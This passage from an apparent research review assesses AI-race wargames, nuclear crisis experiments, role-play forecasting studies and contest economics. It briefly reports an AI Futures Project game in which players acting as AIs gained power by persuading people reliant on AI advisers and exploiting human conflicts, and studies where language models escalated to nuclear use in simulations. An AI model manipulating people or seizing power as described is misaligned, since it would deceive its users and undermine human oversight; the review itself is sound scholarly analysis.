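RAND has also designed games about relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game in which national leaders have to develop AGI and bring it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The game is about how AGI changes the way states behave toward one another. In this game, the race continues after one country builds AGI, because that country may still adopt it badly and its rivals may still have time to respond.

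Breakwater, a game RAND introduced in April 2026, is about preventive attacks, in which a state strikes to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, without waiting for a direct threat. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) sets out the questions behind the game: when the United States or China would use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's AI progress, how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable over time.

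Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise end before reaching these questions. Advisers in those exercises said they would take risks to avoid a permanent disadvantage, but the value of a preventive attack depends on how the rival responds. An attack that delays a rival by six months and provokes a blockade of Taiwan may leave the attacker worse off. The prospect of such a response may also deter the attack. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* approaches the problem without players, offering a framework of variables that make such an attack more or less tempting.

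RAND calls its findings from the early plays of Breakwater initial observations and hypotheses. That label is right, because a handful of games can suggest what leads to an attack but can't measure how often attacks happen. The hypotheses will be more useful if RAND writes them down now and tests them unchanged on new groups of players.

### The AI Futures Project: playing the AI as well

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. In the group's exercises, participants play governments, AI companies and AI systems. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is an account by someone who played a rogue AI in a game that followed the pace of *AI 2027*. Another player in that game represented the entire AI safety community.

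A player in two of these exercises has described both. In the first, similar to a scenario called Plan A, the US government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the player expects it to be. It led an international agreement that succeeded in pausing development, and the humans won easily. In the second, called Optimal China, China's government was worried and competent, and would accept neither a catastrophe nor American dominance. The other players behaved roughly as they expected the real actors to behave, and the AIs won easily.

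The player attributes the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. In Plan A, the United States would probably have won the race if talks had failed, so China gained from almost any agreement that gave it a share of the benefits. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In Optimal China, the Americans had more computing power and more international influence. Neither their government nor their leading company cared much about the danger, so China had nothing to offer them. That game also began only about nine months before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and one of the organizers thought China could have done better by pressing for a deal earlier and more aggressively.

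One useful idea about treaties is that a pause may be much easier to reach when the leading country wants it than when the lagging country does. Two games can't confirm this, since another group might have played China better. They also can't show whether a leading country will want a pause, because the scenario started with the American government already wanting one.

The assumptions about technology matter just as much. In Optimal China, the leading company's AIs made up about a fifth of all AIs at the start and, at one point, more than half. The five largest groups of AIs controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power and money. Whoever got ahead in computing power therefore got ahead in nearly everything. RAND's players could argue about whether coming first brings a lasting advantage, but in this game that advantage was a built-in assumption.

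The AIs are also harder to play than a government. Their player draws a set of goals, which may be harmless, harmful or mixed, and must guess how a highly capable machine would pursue them. In Optimal China, the AIs gained power mainly by persuading people who relied on AI advisers, and took advantage of every conflict between humans. The player who described the game wasn't sure that real AIs will be so persuasive. If they are, human rivalry is more dangerous than a simple contest for first place would suggest, because AIs can exploit it.

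*No Man's Land*, a game from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, sets the rivalry inside the United States. Its eight players take leading roles in AI companies, politics and defense under a president who has promised to fire every federal worker within four years.

### Where the games agree, and why they might

| Exercise | Players act as | What answers their moves | Runs | Main result on racing |
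|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | American and Chinese governments and companies | Rival teams, dice and a facilitator | 43 | Companies race, and no team delays the final deployment |
| Two Moonshots | Advisers to the US president | A script | 6 | Belief in a lasting first-mover advantage goes with more aggressive advice |
| Cyber Surprise | Advisers to the US president | A script | 6 | Many favor striking before their access runs out |
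| Robot Insurgency | Advisers to the US president | A script | 4 | Advice ranges from confronting China to cooperating with it, depending on who is to blame |
| Tsunami | National leaders | Relations with other states | – | Lessons on how states might behave as they build and adopt AGI |
| Breakwater | Competitors in the US–China race | The course of the rivalry | Early plays | Hypotheses about preventive attack |
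| AI Futures Project | Governments, companies, the safety community and AIs | Other players | 2 described here | A pause succeeded when the leading country wanted one |

The clearest shared finding of these exercises is that people who fear a permanent disadvantage favor riskier action. Players recommended riskier action in Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise, and in Intelligence Rising the team in second place sometimes attacked the leader. Both former officials and students showed this pattern, in scripted and open games, so it is unlikely to come from one facilitator's habits.

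Still, all of these games rest on similar premises. The main rivals are the United States and China, very powerful AI is close, and there is little time to decide: a year in Two Moonshots, a week between the turns of Cyber Surprise, nine months in Optimal China. Anyone who believes an enemy is about to win a decisive prize has a reason to take risks, and the formal models also predict risk-taking under that premise. The players may have agreed mostly because they followed the logic of the situation they were given. A better test would be a scenario in which the leader's advantage fades within a year, or in which China's $200 billion program turns out to be a bluff.

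The games also involve some of the same people. Gregory Smith co-wrote the reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the economic games, and RAND analysts both play in the exercises and interpret the notes. The RAND results are therefore one body of evidence rather than several independent confirmations. The total number of games is also unclear. One report covers 26 economic games, and another, which includes Cyber Surprise, combines 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. Both sets include a scenario on business and civil society, so the same games may appear in each.

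The exercises' funding also overlaps. Donors to the Robot Insurgency report include Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, all prominent funders of work on AI risk. Tallinn also co-founded CSER, where Intelligence Rising took shape. RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings, but donors can still affect the evidence by helping decide whether anyone builds a game about an AGI crisis or one about a slow and disappointing technology. The economic games are slight evidence against funding as an explanation, since RAND paid for them from its own resources and the players still struggled with how to keep up with China.

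Axios wrote that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but many of the game's players shared that alarm. The evidence would be more convincing if it came from a game designed and played by people who doubt that AGI is near, or from one in which Chinese officials played their own government.

The games had different results on pauses. Agreements in Intelligence Rising usually came too late or broke down, while the pause in the game modeled on Plan A succeeded. The most obvious difference is that the second game began with an American government determined to get a pause.

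## Wargames run as controlled experiments

Intelligence Rising and the game modeled on Plan A had different rules, players, facilitators and starting positions, so nobody can tell which of these explains their different results on pauses. An experimental wargame addresses this problem by running one game many times, changing a single condition, and assigning players to the versions at random. The main examples concern nuclear weapons rather than AI, but they test whether a threatened rival takes more risk, which is one of the claims behind the prediction of a reckless AI race.

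### What random assignment adds

Suppose a business school runs the café exercise with 40 groups of students playing the chain. The teacher draws lots to decide which 20 groups hear that head office wants a profit within three months and which 20 hear that it can wait three years. Some groups are bolder than others, but the draw will tend to spread them evenly over the two versions. If 14 of the three-month groups sell coffee at a loss and only five of the three-year groups do, the deadline very probably caused the difference.

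The teacher still doesn't know how often real chains sell at a loss, or how much a deadline would change what they do.

The method also has drawbacks. Every group must start from the same position, and no facilitator can improvise, or the versions will differ in more than the deadline. If two teams respond to each other, each game takes its own course and counts as one observation, however many people play it. To deal with these problems, one of the two largest studies removed the opponent, and the other replaced the facilitator with software.

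### The International Crisis Wargame

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) asked whether the ability to hack nuclear command systems makes nuclear war more likely. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at locations including the US Naval War College, Norway, Argentina and Stanford. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience.

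Each team of four to six people acts as the cabinet of Our State. A neighbor with equal forces, Other State, has stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. Some teams learn that they have an exploit, a way of hacking into Other State's nuclear command network that would probably stop it from launching. Some learn that they have a vulnerability, so Other State can do the same to them. Others have both or neither. The team picks from 16 possible responses and writes a plan. It then gets a second scenario, in which Other State has invaded and is considering a nuclear strike. Nobody plays Other State, and the second scenario is the same whatever the team did in the first, so the researchers can compare all the plans.

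| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% did in the second, although 81% put their nuclear forces on alert.

The vulnerable teams didn't rush to fire their nuclear weapons, although many theorists expect a state that might lose control of its weapons to use them while it still can. Among players on teams with a vulnerability and no exploit, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Several doubted that their own weapons would work. However, many vulnerable teams planned to let lower-ranking commanders, or even automatic systems, launch the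 weapons, accepting a higher risk of accidental war so that they could still retaliate. This is closer to what people fear in an AI race than a first strike would be, because a side that felt threatened gave up a safety control.

The exploit had a larger effect. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues had described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words, with the same doubts about how long the effect would last, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Forty-three teams described a plan to disarm Other State, and 39 of those plans included the cyberattack. Nineteen of the 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes or raids.

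Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise also wanted to use access that might soon vanish, but every group had that access. The International Crisis Wargame included teams without it, and they were less aggressive, so it is better evidence that a temporary advantage can itself push people toward attack.

The nuclear-use figures rest on few teams. If the conditions were about equal in size, each had roughly 28 teams, so 21% is about six teams and 11% about three. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time, so the study can't establish that a vulnerability makes a team with an exploit less likely to use nuclear weapons. But about nine of the roughly 56 teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, and none of the teams without one did, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

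The researchers deliberately made the exploit far more powerful than a real one would probably be, reasoning that if even this exploit changed nothing, weaker ones wouldn't either. Since it did change something, the game provides little evidence of how much a realistic exploit would matter. The teams also never found out how Other State would respond to an attack on its nuclear command, and its response might have made them more careful or more desperate.

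### SIGNAL, and a survey that disagreed with it

SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands) is an online game with live opponents. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analyzes 425 three-player games to find out whether smaller, more precise nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Some strategists think such weapons keep the peace by making threats more believable, while others think they make nuclear war easier to start.

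Each player runs a country on a map of hexagons for up to five rounds and tries to build more, gather more resources and lose less territory than the others. In each round, players first place tokens on the map and lay cards face down to show what they might do, which lets them bluff. They then act and collect income. Two of the three countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, they had only large weapons, each of which permanently destroys six hexagons. In the other 216, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and another that disables infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

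The published estimates imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games in both versions. The margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the smaller weapons could have raised or lowered that rate modestly, but not by a large amount.

Reddie and Goldblum then surveyed 208 people on the same question. Respondents read about three crises based on situations in the game and advised their country's leader. About 33% of those whose country had only large nuclear weapons recommended a nuclear option at some point, compared with about 64% of those whose country also had the smaller ones.

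The same researchers varied the same condition in both methods and found no detectable effect in the SIGNAL games but a large effect in the survey. They attribute the difference to the two laboratory settings and call for more study. One likely reason is that survey respondents could recommend as many options as they liked, and those with the smaller weapons had more nuclear options on their list. When the researchers counted only each person's top recommendation, the estimates were about 9% and 15%, and chance could explain the gap. Another possibility is that players used nuclear weapons in most SIGNAL games anyway, which left less room for an increase.

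A survey about an AI race could go wrong in the same way. If it offered one cautious policy and four ways of speeding up, many people would choose at least one of the four, and the researchers might conclude that the public wants a race.

SIGNAL's data can also be used to check for the last-round effect that makes the final deployments in Intelligence Rising hard to interpret. When Reddie and Goldblum removed the last round from the data, the share of games with nuclear use fell from 73% to about 61% with large weapons only, and to about 66% with both kinds. So in most games with nuclear use, a player used a nuclear weapon while the rival could still retaliate.

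### Why some games escalate and others don't

Players used nuclear weapons in 73% of SIGNAL games and in 9% of plans for the harsher scenario of the International Crisis Wargame. Several design differences could explain the gap. A SIGNAL player is a lone volunteer competing for a score on an abstract map, where a nuclear card is another way to win. In the International Crisis Wargame, experienced professionals act as a cabinet and have to persuade one another. One player reported that colleagues had "overruled and impeached" the team's head of government for pushing nuclear use.

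*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts a similar contrast at RAND in the 1950s, when its mathematicians and its social scientists each built games about nuclear war. The mathematicians were quick to launch, while the social scientists held back. How often players take an action in a single game is therefore very weak evidence of how often real leaders would do the same.

Some of the best evidence of restraint comes from archives rather than experiments. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of games in which senior American officials faced possible nuclear war. According to a review by Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, there were 26 games, played between 1958 and 1972. The officials generally chose not to launch. Pauly searched the records for their reasons, and one game could supply several:

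- Fear of retaliation or escalation came up in 12 games.
- Doubt that nuclear weapons would be useful came up in nine.
- Concern for reputation came up in eight.
- Ethical objections came up in three.
- Reluctance to set a precedent came up in one.

In one game, DETEX, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, but the players still couldn't see how bombing would deter further attacks. The players resisted the behavior that the rules encouraged, so the rules did not fix this result.

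Ludvik's main reservations are that about a quarter of Pauly's classifications are debatable and that even the appendix describes most of the scenarios in only a few words. One is described only as a "Poland crisis", and if it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, it isn't surprising that nobody used nuclear weapons. The games also had no control group, so Pauly could record the reasons players gave but could not remove one of them to test whether players would still show restraint.

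Even so, the archive and the International Crisis Wargame are strong evidence against the view that wargames always escalate because players want something to happen. The racing in Intelligence Rising therefore can't be explained simply by its being a game, which strengthens the case for taking the AI games seriously.

Restraint in nuclear games is not a good basis for predicting restraint in an AI race, though. The officials held back mainly because they expected retaliation and saw little military use for the weapons. A company that trains a more powerful model with less safety testing expects the model to be useful and doesn't expect a rival to destroy the company in response, although concern for its reputation might still restrain it. The nuclear results do suggest that an AI race will be calmer if whoever speeds up suffers quick and visible harm.

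Designers can also leave out the political obstacles that leaders face in real crises, which makes drastic action easier in the game than it would be in life. *Politically unthinkable*, an article on Cold War scenarios of a Soviet first strike, argues that scenarios should include these obstacles. In an AI game, they might be a board that can dismiss the chief executive, a parliament that controls the budget or engineers who threaten to resign.

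### Language models as players

Language models, the AI systems that power chatbots, can stand in for human players, who are in short supply. They can play thousands of games for less than it costs to fly one team of officials to a conference.

Researchers began seriously using wargames as controlled experiments on AI models in 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight rival nations in a turn-based simulation. All five models tested showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on overall approach but differed significantly in particular actions, and some of the differences depended on the model. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their figures are mainly of historical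 interest.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a more recent study in 2026, which Panda and Reddie (2026) summarize in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Three leading models faced one another in 21 match-ups and had to reflect on the situation and forecast the rival's behavior before acting. Nuclear signaling by at least one side and the use of tactical nuclear weapons each occurred in 95% of the games, and strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76%. If each match-up was one game, 95% is 20 of the 21 games and 76% is 16.

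More runs would make these figures more precise only as measurements of the models. Payne's 21 games are evidence about three players, and a thousand more games with the same models would still be evidence about the same three. Panda and Reddie therefore call it a category error to substitute such games for wargames, which exist to study human judgment. Payne himself presents his results as evidence about machines rather than human decisions.

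The writing that models learn from is a skewed record of how people think about nuclear war, which weakens the argument that models might reproduce human behavior because they learn from human writing. Panda and Reddie point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and much less with backing down or ending a war. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private meetings whose records rarely reach a training set. Panda and Reddie admit that this explanation of why models escalate is uncertain. Payne has suggested another cause, a common training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behavior.

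The problem could be worse for an AI race. Texts about AI contain many predictions that companies and governments will race, along with accounts of games in which they did. A model that races when it plays a company may be repeating those predictions, so its behavior is not independent evidence that they are right. Many of the human players of Intelligence Rising also expected a race beforehand. But people also draw on experience, such as working for a cautious boss or losing a budget fight, and little of that is written down for a model to learn from.

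Runs with language models are still useful for preparation. Panda and Reddie recommend using the models to build scenarios, test them for contradictions before people play, and sort the notes afterwards. A designer could also run a draft AI-race game a thousand times to see whether a small change in wording reverses the result, then save the expensive human sessions for a version whose results hold up. And if governments start to rely on models for advice in a crisis, a model's tendency to escalate will matter whether or not it resembles a human one.

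### What a controlled AI-race game would vary

None of the AI-race exercises described so far randomly assigns players to different versions of one game, and no wargame that does so seems to have been published. The closest study is the simple laboratory experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments and funders to support more experimental wargaming, but it concerns AI in nuclear command rather than competition to build AI.

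Three conditions would be most useful to vary, because the formal models and the existing games disagree about them or take them for granted:

- **The lead.** Some teams would start level with their rival, some six months ahead and some six months behind. This would test whether lagging teams take more risk, or whether the leader does when it can see a rival close behind.
- **Verification.** Some teams could inspect the rival's data centers before signing an agreement and others would have to trust its word. Drawing lots would guard against the possibility that only cooperative groups ask for verification.
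- **Beliefs about the prize.** Some briefings would present a lead in AGI as permanent and others as brief, which is the comparison that Two Moonshots lacked.

Researchers could test all three in the same set of games by randomly assigning each condition separately. The main obstacle is the number of games required. If half the teams cut safety work in one version and 70% do in another, a study needs about 180 games, 90 of each version, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two teams of five in each game, that means 1,800 players, three times as many as in the International Crisis Wargame. Replacing the rival team with a script would cut the number to 900, but researchers could no longer observe how rivals respond to each other. Having one person play each side would require only 360 players, but they would have no colleagues to overrule them.

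The designers would also have to make sure the rules don't determine the result. They could score teams on how their country or company fares, counting a lasting pause as one of the good outcomes, and run the same number of rounds in every game without announcing which is the last. They should pre-register their main hypothesis and their definition of cutting safety work.

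## How well role-play and wargames have forecast real decisions

Random assignment can show that a condition changes what players do, but not whether players do what the real parties would have done. A direct test is to have people act out a real conflict without knowing how it ended, then compare their decision with the actual one. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School (not the Armstrong who modeled AI races) and Kesten Green did this with strikes, business deals and one near-war.

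### Disguised conflicts

For example, in role-plays of a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, Green gave each player, usually a student, one of five roles: two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players read their roles before they read about the dispute, put on name badges and negotiated, usually for 45 minutes to an hour. They then marked the result on a list of possible decisions. In 18 of the 22 groups, the players reached the same agreement as the real parties.

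Armstrong (2001) reported in *Role Playing* that, on average across five conflicts, role-plays matched the real decision 56% of the time, while people who read about the conflict and gave their opinion were right 16% of the time.

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) also asked 558 game theorists for forecasts by email, and 21 sent them. Across six conflicts, role-play was right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37%, novices using their own judgement 28%, and a random pick from the list of possible decisions 27%.

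Critics suggested that game theory might do better on other kinds of conflict. For Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, he therefore added three cases of the types that game theorists had already tried to forecast. He also dropped one older case because only one side had taken part in the role-play. The percentages of correct forecasts for the remaining eight were:

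| What the parties had to settle | Chance | Novices | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the Dutch government would give in to artists occupying a museum | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Whether American football players would strike over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Whether a supermarket chain would join an appliance maker's discount plan | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Whether a telephone company would sell to a larger one, and on whose terms | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
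| How many new steel plants a divided board would buy | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| How to settle one employee's complaint about her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Whether Iraq would attack Syria over the Euphrates in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| How to settle the nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

These results differ from what people expect. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to guess how accurate each method would be, the median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

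A single role-play was still wrong more than a third of the time, but pooling the groups' results was more accurate. In seven of the eight conflicts, the most common outcome across the 10 to 22 groups matched the real one, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three. In the telephone takeover, only 40% of groups reached the real outcome, but no other outcome was as common. Pooling removes only the mistakes that differ from group to group, so adding more groups won't help if they all get the same misleading briefing.

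### Why playing beat thinking

Armstrong tested whether the role-players did well only because the role descriptions told them what each side wanted. He gave the descriptions to 48 pairs of people and asked them to discuss the conflict from the parties' point of view before forecasting. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the descriptions.

A later experiment, reported in *Role Thinking*, covered nine conflicts. Twenty-seven naval postgraduates and 103 second-year students tried to put themselves in each party's position and predict its decision. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, little better than the 28% expected from guessing. When groups of novices role-played the same conflicts, they were right 60% of the time.

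Armstrong's explanation is that a conflict is a chain of reactions, and forecasting errors compound along it. A forecaster who guesses each of four successive reactions correctly 75% of the time gets the whole sequence right only 32% of the time (0.75⁴). Players don't have to guess the other side's reaction, because another player supplies it. The experiments don't rule out other explanations. For example, arguing face to face may make people as stubborn as real negotiators.

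The results cast doubt on a common way of forecasting an AI race, in which a well-informed writer imagines how Beijing or a rival company sees the situation and works out what it will do. In these conflicts, that kind of reasoning did about as well as chance. In the same line of research, experts who worked systematically from similar past conflicts did somewhat better than chance, though the students' role-plays were more accurate.

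The case that Green dropped most closely resembles an AI company weighing safety against sales. In 1969 scientists advising the US Food and Drug Administration wanted the drug company Upjohn to withdraw Panalba, an antibiotic. Armstrong had 83 groups in 12 countries play the company's board, with nobody playing the regulator. None withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to keep selling it and fight the ban, as Upjohn did. Only 2% of the 71 people who answered as themselves made that choice.

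So a role can lead people to do things they would reject in their own name. This somewhat supports the view that the safety-minded players of Intelligence Rising, who never delayed a final deployment, were responding to their position and not just caricaturing chief executives. But Armstrong made up some details of the Panalba case to make it obvious how extreme it was, so his role-played boards didn't face quite the same choice as Upjohn's.

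Role-play forecast the Panalba decision well without an opposing side, but so did the game theorists, who were right 84% of the time. One-sided exercises like RAND's may therefore be good at predicting what a committee will want, but without the advantage that live opponents gave role-play in the other cases.

### Objections to the studies

Eight conflicts is a small sample, but role-play beat the game theorists in all eight, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the methods were equally good. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, also removed the conflicts one at a time from Green's first set and found that role-play kept its lead. These checks show that the lead within the set isn't a fluke, but they can't show that the set resembles other conflicts, and only one of the eight was between states.

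The choice of cases could also favor role-play, because researchers are drawn to surprising conflicts, which are the ones ordinary judgement fails to predict. Armstrong replied that role-play reduced novices' errors by about half for both the easier and the harder cases. This only partly answers the objection, because the comparison leaves out the unsurprising conflicts that nobody wrote up.

Hindsight is a more serious worry. Green acknowledged that the lists of possible decisions for six of the eight conflicts were written after those conflicts ended. Such a list is sure to include the right answer, which a real forecaster may not think of. The football and nurses' disputes don't have this problem, and role-play averaged 71% on them, against about 39% for both the game theorists and the novices. Armstrong had published his forecast of a football strike in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* in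 July 1982, well before the players walked out. These two labor disputes are the best evidence in the series, though they are a narrow basis for a general method.

Green also checked whether scoring each forecast as right or wrong was too crude. Five raters scored each listed option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6, the game theorists' forecasts 4.3 and random picks 4.1.

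The game theorists may not have used much game theory. Economics students who read their explanations found little sign of it, and Green accepts that none of the game theorists seems to have built a formal model. The result is therefore better evidence about game theorists' judgement than about mathematical models like those of the AI race.

Two collaborators, Green and Armstrong, produced nearly all of this evidence. Armstrong, whose data Green used, disclosed that he had told Green before the reviews that the journal would accept Green's paper if he answered any substantive concerns. Green replied to commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), maintaining that their concerns did not threaten his conclusion. Armstrong called for believers in game theory to repeat the study, which would be the best safeguard against bias from the researchers' own hopes.

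### The Sigma games on Vietnam

The wargames with the strongest reputation for foresight are the Sigma games, which the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran on the conflict in Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967. According to the catalogue entry for the agency's *Sigma I 64 Final Report*, that game took place in April 1964, with three teams of about 15 players from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies. The controllers decided outcomes by judgement rather than fixed rules.

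The games repeatedly indicated that the United States couldn't win by bombing alone or by fighting a limited war, and couldn't control how the conflict escalated, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense. These findings held across different scenarios, rules and players. In 1964, experts on the region played the North Vietnamese leaders and responded to limited bombing by sending large numbers of troops into the South. Hanoi did much the same after the real bombing campaign began in March 1965. The Hoover Institution calls the predictions "strikingly accurate".

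That's an impressive record, but it is hard to say how much of it came from playing. Armstrong's students knew nothing about the conflicts they acted out, whereas the Sigma players included some of the people who knew North Vietnam best. Those experts might have given the same warning in a memo. To find out, we would need a record of what they predicted before they played, to compare with what they did in the game. The controllers also decided how much damage the bombing did, so the finding that it would fail was partly their own opinion.

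The accurate part was also mostly about consequences, namely that the North would fight on if the United States bombed. Armstrong cites a Pentagon role-play, described by the journalist David Halberstam, in which officers concluded that not bombing at all would be better than bombing. Nobody can check what would have happened without bombing, because the United States did bomb. Not every game in the series was accurate. The scenario for a 1966 game had North Vietnam, weakened by famine, agreeing to scale down the war, which never happened. The designers chose that premise, not the players, but an official who relied on the game would still have been misled. Other games came late. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma II 65 Final Report* covers a week in July 1965, when the bombing was already under way.

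Officials made little use of the warnings, although McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took part in the series. William Bundy, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, thought the conclusions too harsh. According to a Hoover Institution account, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, also couldn't believe the discouraging findings that RAND brought him from South Vietnam. Managers at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity firm, role-played their competitors in a new market and ignored the result because it contradicted their beliefs. One of them later told Green that the exercise had correctly predicted what happened.

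### Hits without the misses

The Sigma games are probably famous partly because they were ignored. If President Johnson had heeded them and not bombed North Vietnam, nobody would know whether they were right. A warning can usually be tested only if leaders ignore it. People also have little reason to retell the story of a game that predicted something that didn't happen.

Students at Washington and Lee University left a much better record. Starting in 1908, they held mock conventions to predict whom the party out of power would nominate for president, and by 1984 they had been right 13 times out of 18. Reporting only the 13 successes would have made the method look nearly infallible. Because the record included the misses, Armstrong could compare the conventions with opinion polls. In the 12 elections that had both, the conventions were no more accurate than the polls, with each right eight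 times.

No comparable list exists for wargames in general. Many are secret, few state a prediction clearly enough to score, and reports often describe so many different events that some will resemble whatever happens next. The Sigma games show that a wargame can give a correct warning, but without a count of the failures, we can't tell how much to trust the next wargame.

### If games aren't forecasts

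Many wargamers would say that scoring games this way misses their purpose. Peter Perla, who wrote *The Art of Wargaming*, and Robert Rubel, formerly of the US Naval War College, argue that wargames are meant to produce understanding and possible courses of action, not forecasts. Players learn where a plan is weak, what information they would want and how an opponent might surprise them. RAND similarly describes its AI exercises as preparation instead of prediction.

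The view is sound for long, free-form games. It doesn't conflict with Green's results, because he used many groups to forecast a single decision with a short list of outcomes.

But anyone who defends Intelligence Rising by saying it isn't a forecast can cite its races between companies only as evidence that companies could race, not that they will. Preparation also involves some prediction, since a government can't prepare for everything. If officials spend money on stopping a Chinese sabotage campaign because one came up in a game, they have treated it as more likely than the dangers they didn't prepare for.

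### What the AI games have in common with the successful forecasts

Armstrong concluded that role-play works best for forecasting when two parties are in conflict over a large change and there is little information about similar past events. An AI race seems to fit these conditions well, and the lack of good precedents is a reason to use role-play.

Intelligence Rising has live rivals who respond to each other, the feature that mattered most in Green's studies. It also ends with a clear choice between deploying and waiting, similar to the short lists of options that Green's players chose from. RAND's scripted scenarios offer prepared courses of action but no rival.

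Green's role-plays differ from AI wargames more than they resemble them. His players received a page about real people with known demands and a known history, whereas nobody knows who will run the leading AI companies or the White House when the later rounds of an AI game are set. His players also had one decision to make, often at one meeting, while a full game of Intelligence Rising covers a decade, and an early error affects everything after it. His conflicts were over things that existed, such as refrigerators, steel plants and the dam on the Euphrates, but players in an AI game have to react to the designers' guesses about what radically transformative AI can do and how often it fails. The mock conventions also suggest that the advantage of role-play may disappear when many parties are involved.

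Armstrong notes that players can behave quite differently depending on whether they are told to act as they themselves would in the role or as they think the real person would. He doesn't know which instruction produces better forecasts, so he recommends trying both and trusting the results less if they disagree. Most of the people who played Chinese leaders in Intelligence Rising could only guess, as outsiders, how the real leaders would act.

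The method would be better supported for smaller AI questions, such as whether a particular company will postpone a release after a regulator objects, or whether two companies will agree on a common safety test this year. Armstrong advises running about ten sessions, half of them with a second description of the situation. With two players a side, that takes 40 people for an hour or two each, far fewer than a controlled wargame would need. Researchers could publish their forecasts in advance, as Armstrong did with the football strike, instead of matching old games to recent events. Accurate forecasts would make role-play more credible for predicting AI companies' next decisions, but they would not validate a game about the 2030s.

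## Overbidding in contest experiments

Since the late 1980s, economists have used laboratory volunteers and small cash prizes to study contests, in which nobody gets their spending back. The results bear directly on the claim that rivals in an AI race will overspend. Unlike Green's role-plays, these experiments have no roles, briefings or arguments. In most of them, each participant chooses how much to spend (the bid) and then learns who won.

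Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, explain why economists study contests in such a simple setting. In wars, lobbying and patent races, outsiders can often see who won but not how much each side spent. In a laboratory, researchers set the prize and record every bid, so they can compare actual spending with the theory's predictions.

### Three ways to pick a winner

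In a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, a player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. In a raffle, for example, someone who buys 10 of the 40 tickets sold has a 25% chance of the prize, and nobody gets their ticket money back.

In an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins for certain, but everyone pays. For example, two firms might each build a sample bridge at their own expense for a city that will hire whichever firm builds the longer one.

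In a rank-order tournament, the best performance wins, and performance is effort plus luck. If a shop gives a bonus to whoever sells the most, the hardest worker usually gets it, but sometimes a big customer happens to walk up to someone else. Each extra hour of work also tends to be harder than the last, because people get tired.

A single formula connects the lottery and the all-pay auction. Each player's spending is raised to some power *r*, and their chance of winning is their share of the resulting total. When *r* is 0, spending makes no difference. When *r* is 1, the contest is a lottery, and a side that outspends its rival two to one wins two times in three. That side wins four times in five when *r* is 2, and about 999 times in 1,000 when *r* is 10, which is almost an all-pay auction.

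### What the theory predicts for a lottery

Suppose a player spends *x*, the rivals together spend *Y*, and the prize is worth *V*. The player's expected profit is

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

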